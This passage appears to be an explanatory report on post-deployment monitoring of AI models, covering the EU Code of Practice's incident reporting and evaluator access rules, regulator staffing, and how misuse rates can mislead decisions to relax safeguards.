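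More testing after release can help when reports are hard to interpret. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a randomised trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual reports could not easily have shown this, because many older patients have heart attacks anyway. AI developers face the same difficulty with harms that also happen without AI, such as fraud. They could compare similar groups of users with and without a new feature.

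The EU Code also requires monitoring after release. Developers can choose among methods such as user feedback, rewards for finding flaws, and logs that protect privacy. They must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators access to the model at no charge, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Developers must revise their risk report if incidents, near misses, new tools or new kinds of use seriously undermine their case for safety. If the cause is a change they are making themselves, they must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. They must report a death connected to the model within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

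A model's record in deployment can reopen a decision that the tests had settled, but somebody has to examine that record. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter said that the AI safety unit at the EU's AI Office should grow to 100 staff. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that the Act's threshold for presuming a model risky, which is based on the computing power used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models.

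Once a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, Google may adjust its safeguards based on the record of similar models, including how often people tried to misuse them and how serious the results were. Frequent attempts call for stronger safeguards, but lighter ones may be enough if attempts are rare. But good safeguards discourage attempts, so Google could see a low rate and relax the safeguards that produced it. It could reduce this risk by counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones, and by loosening a safeguard for a small group of vetted users first.
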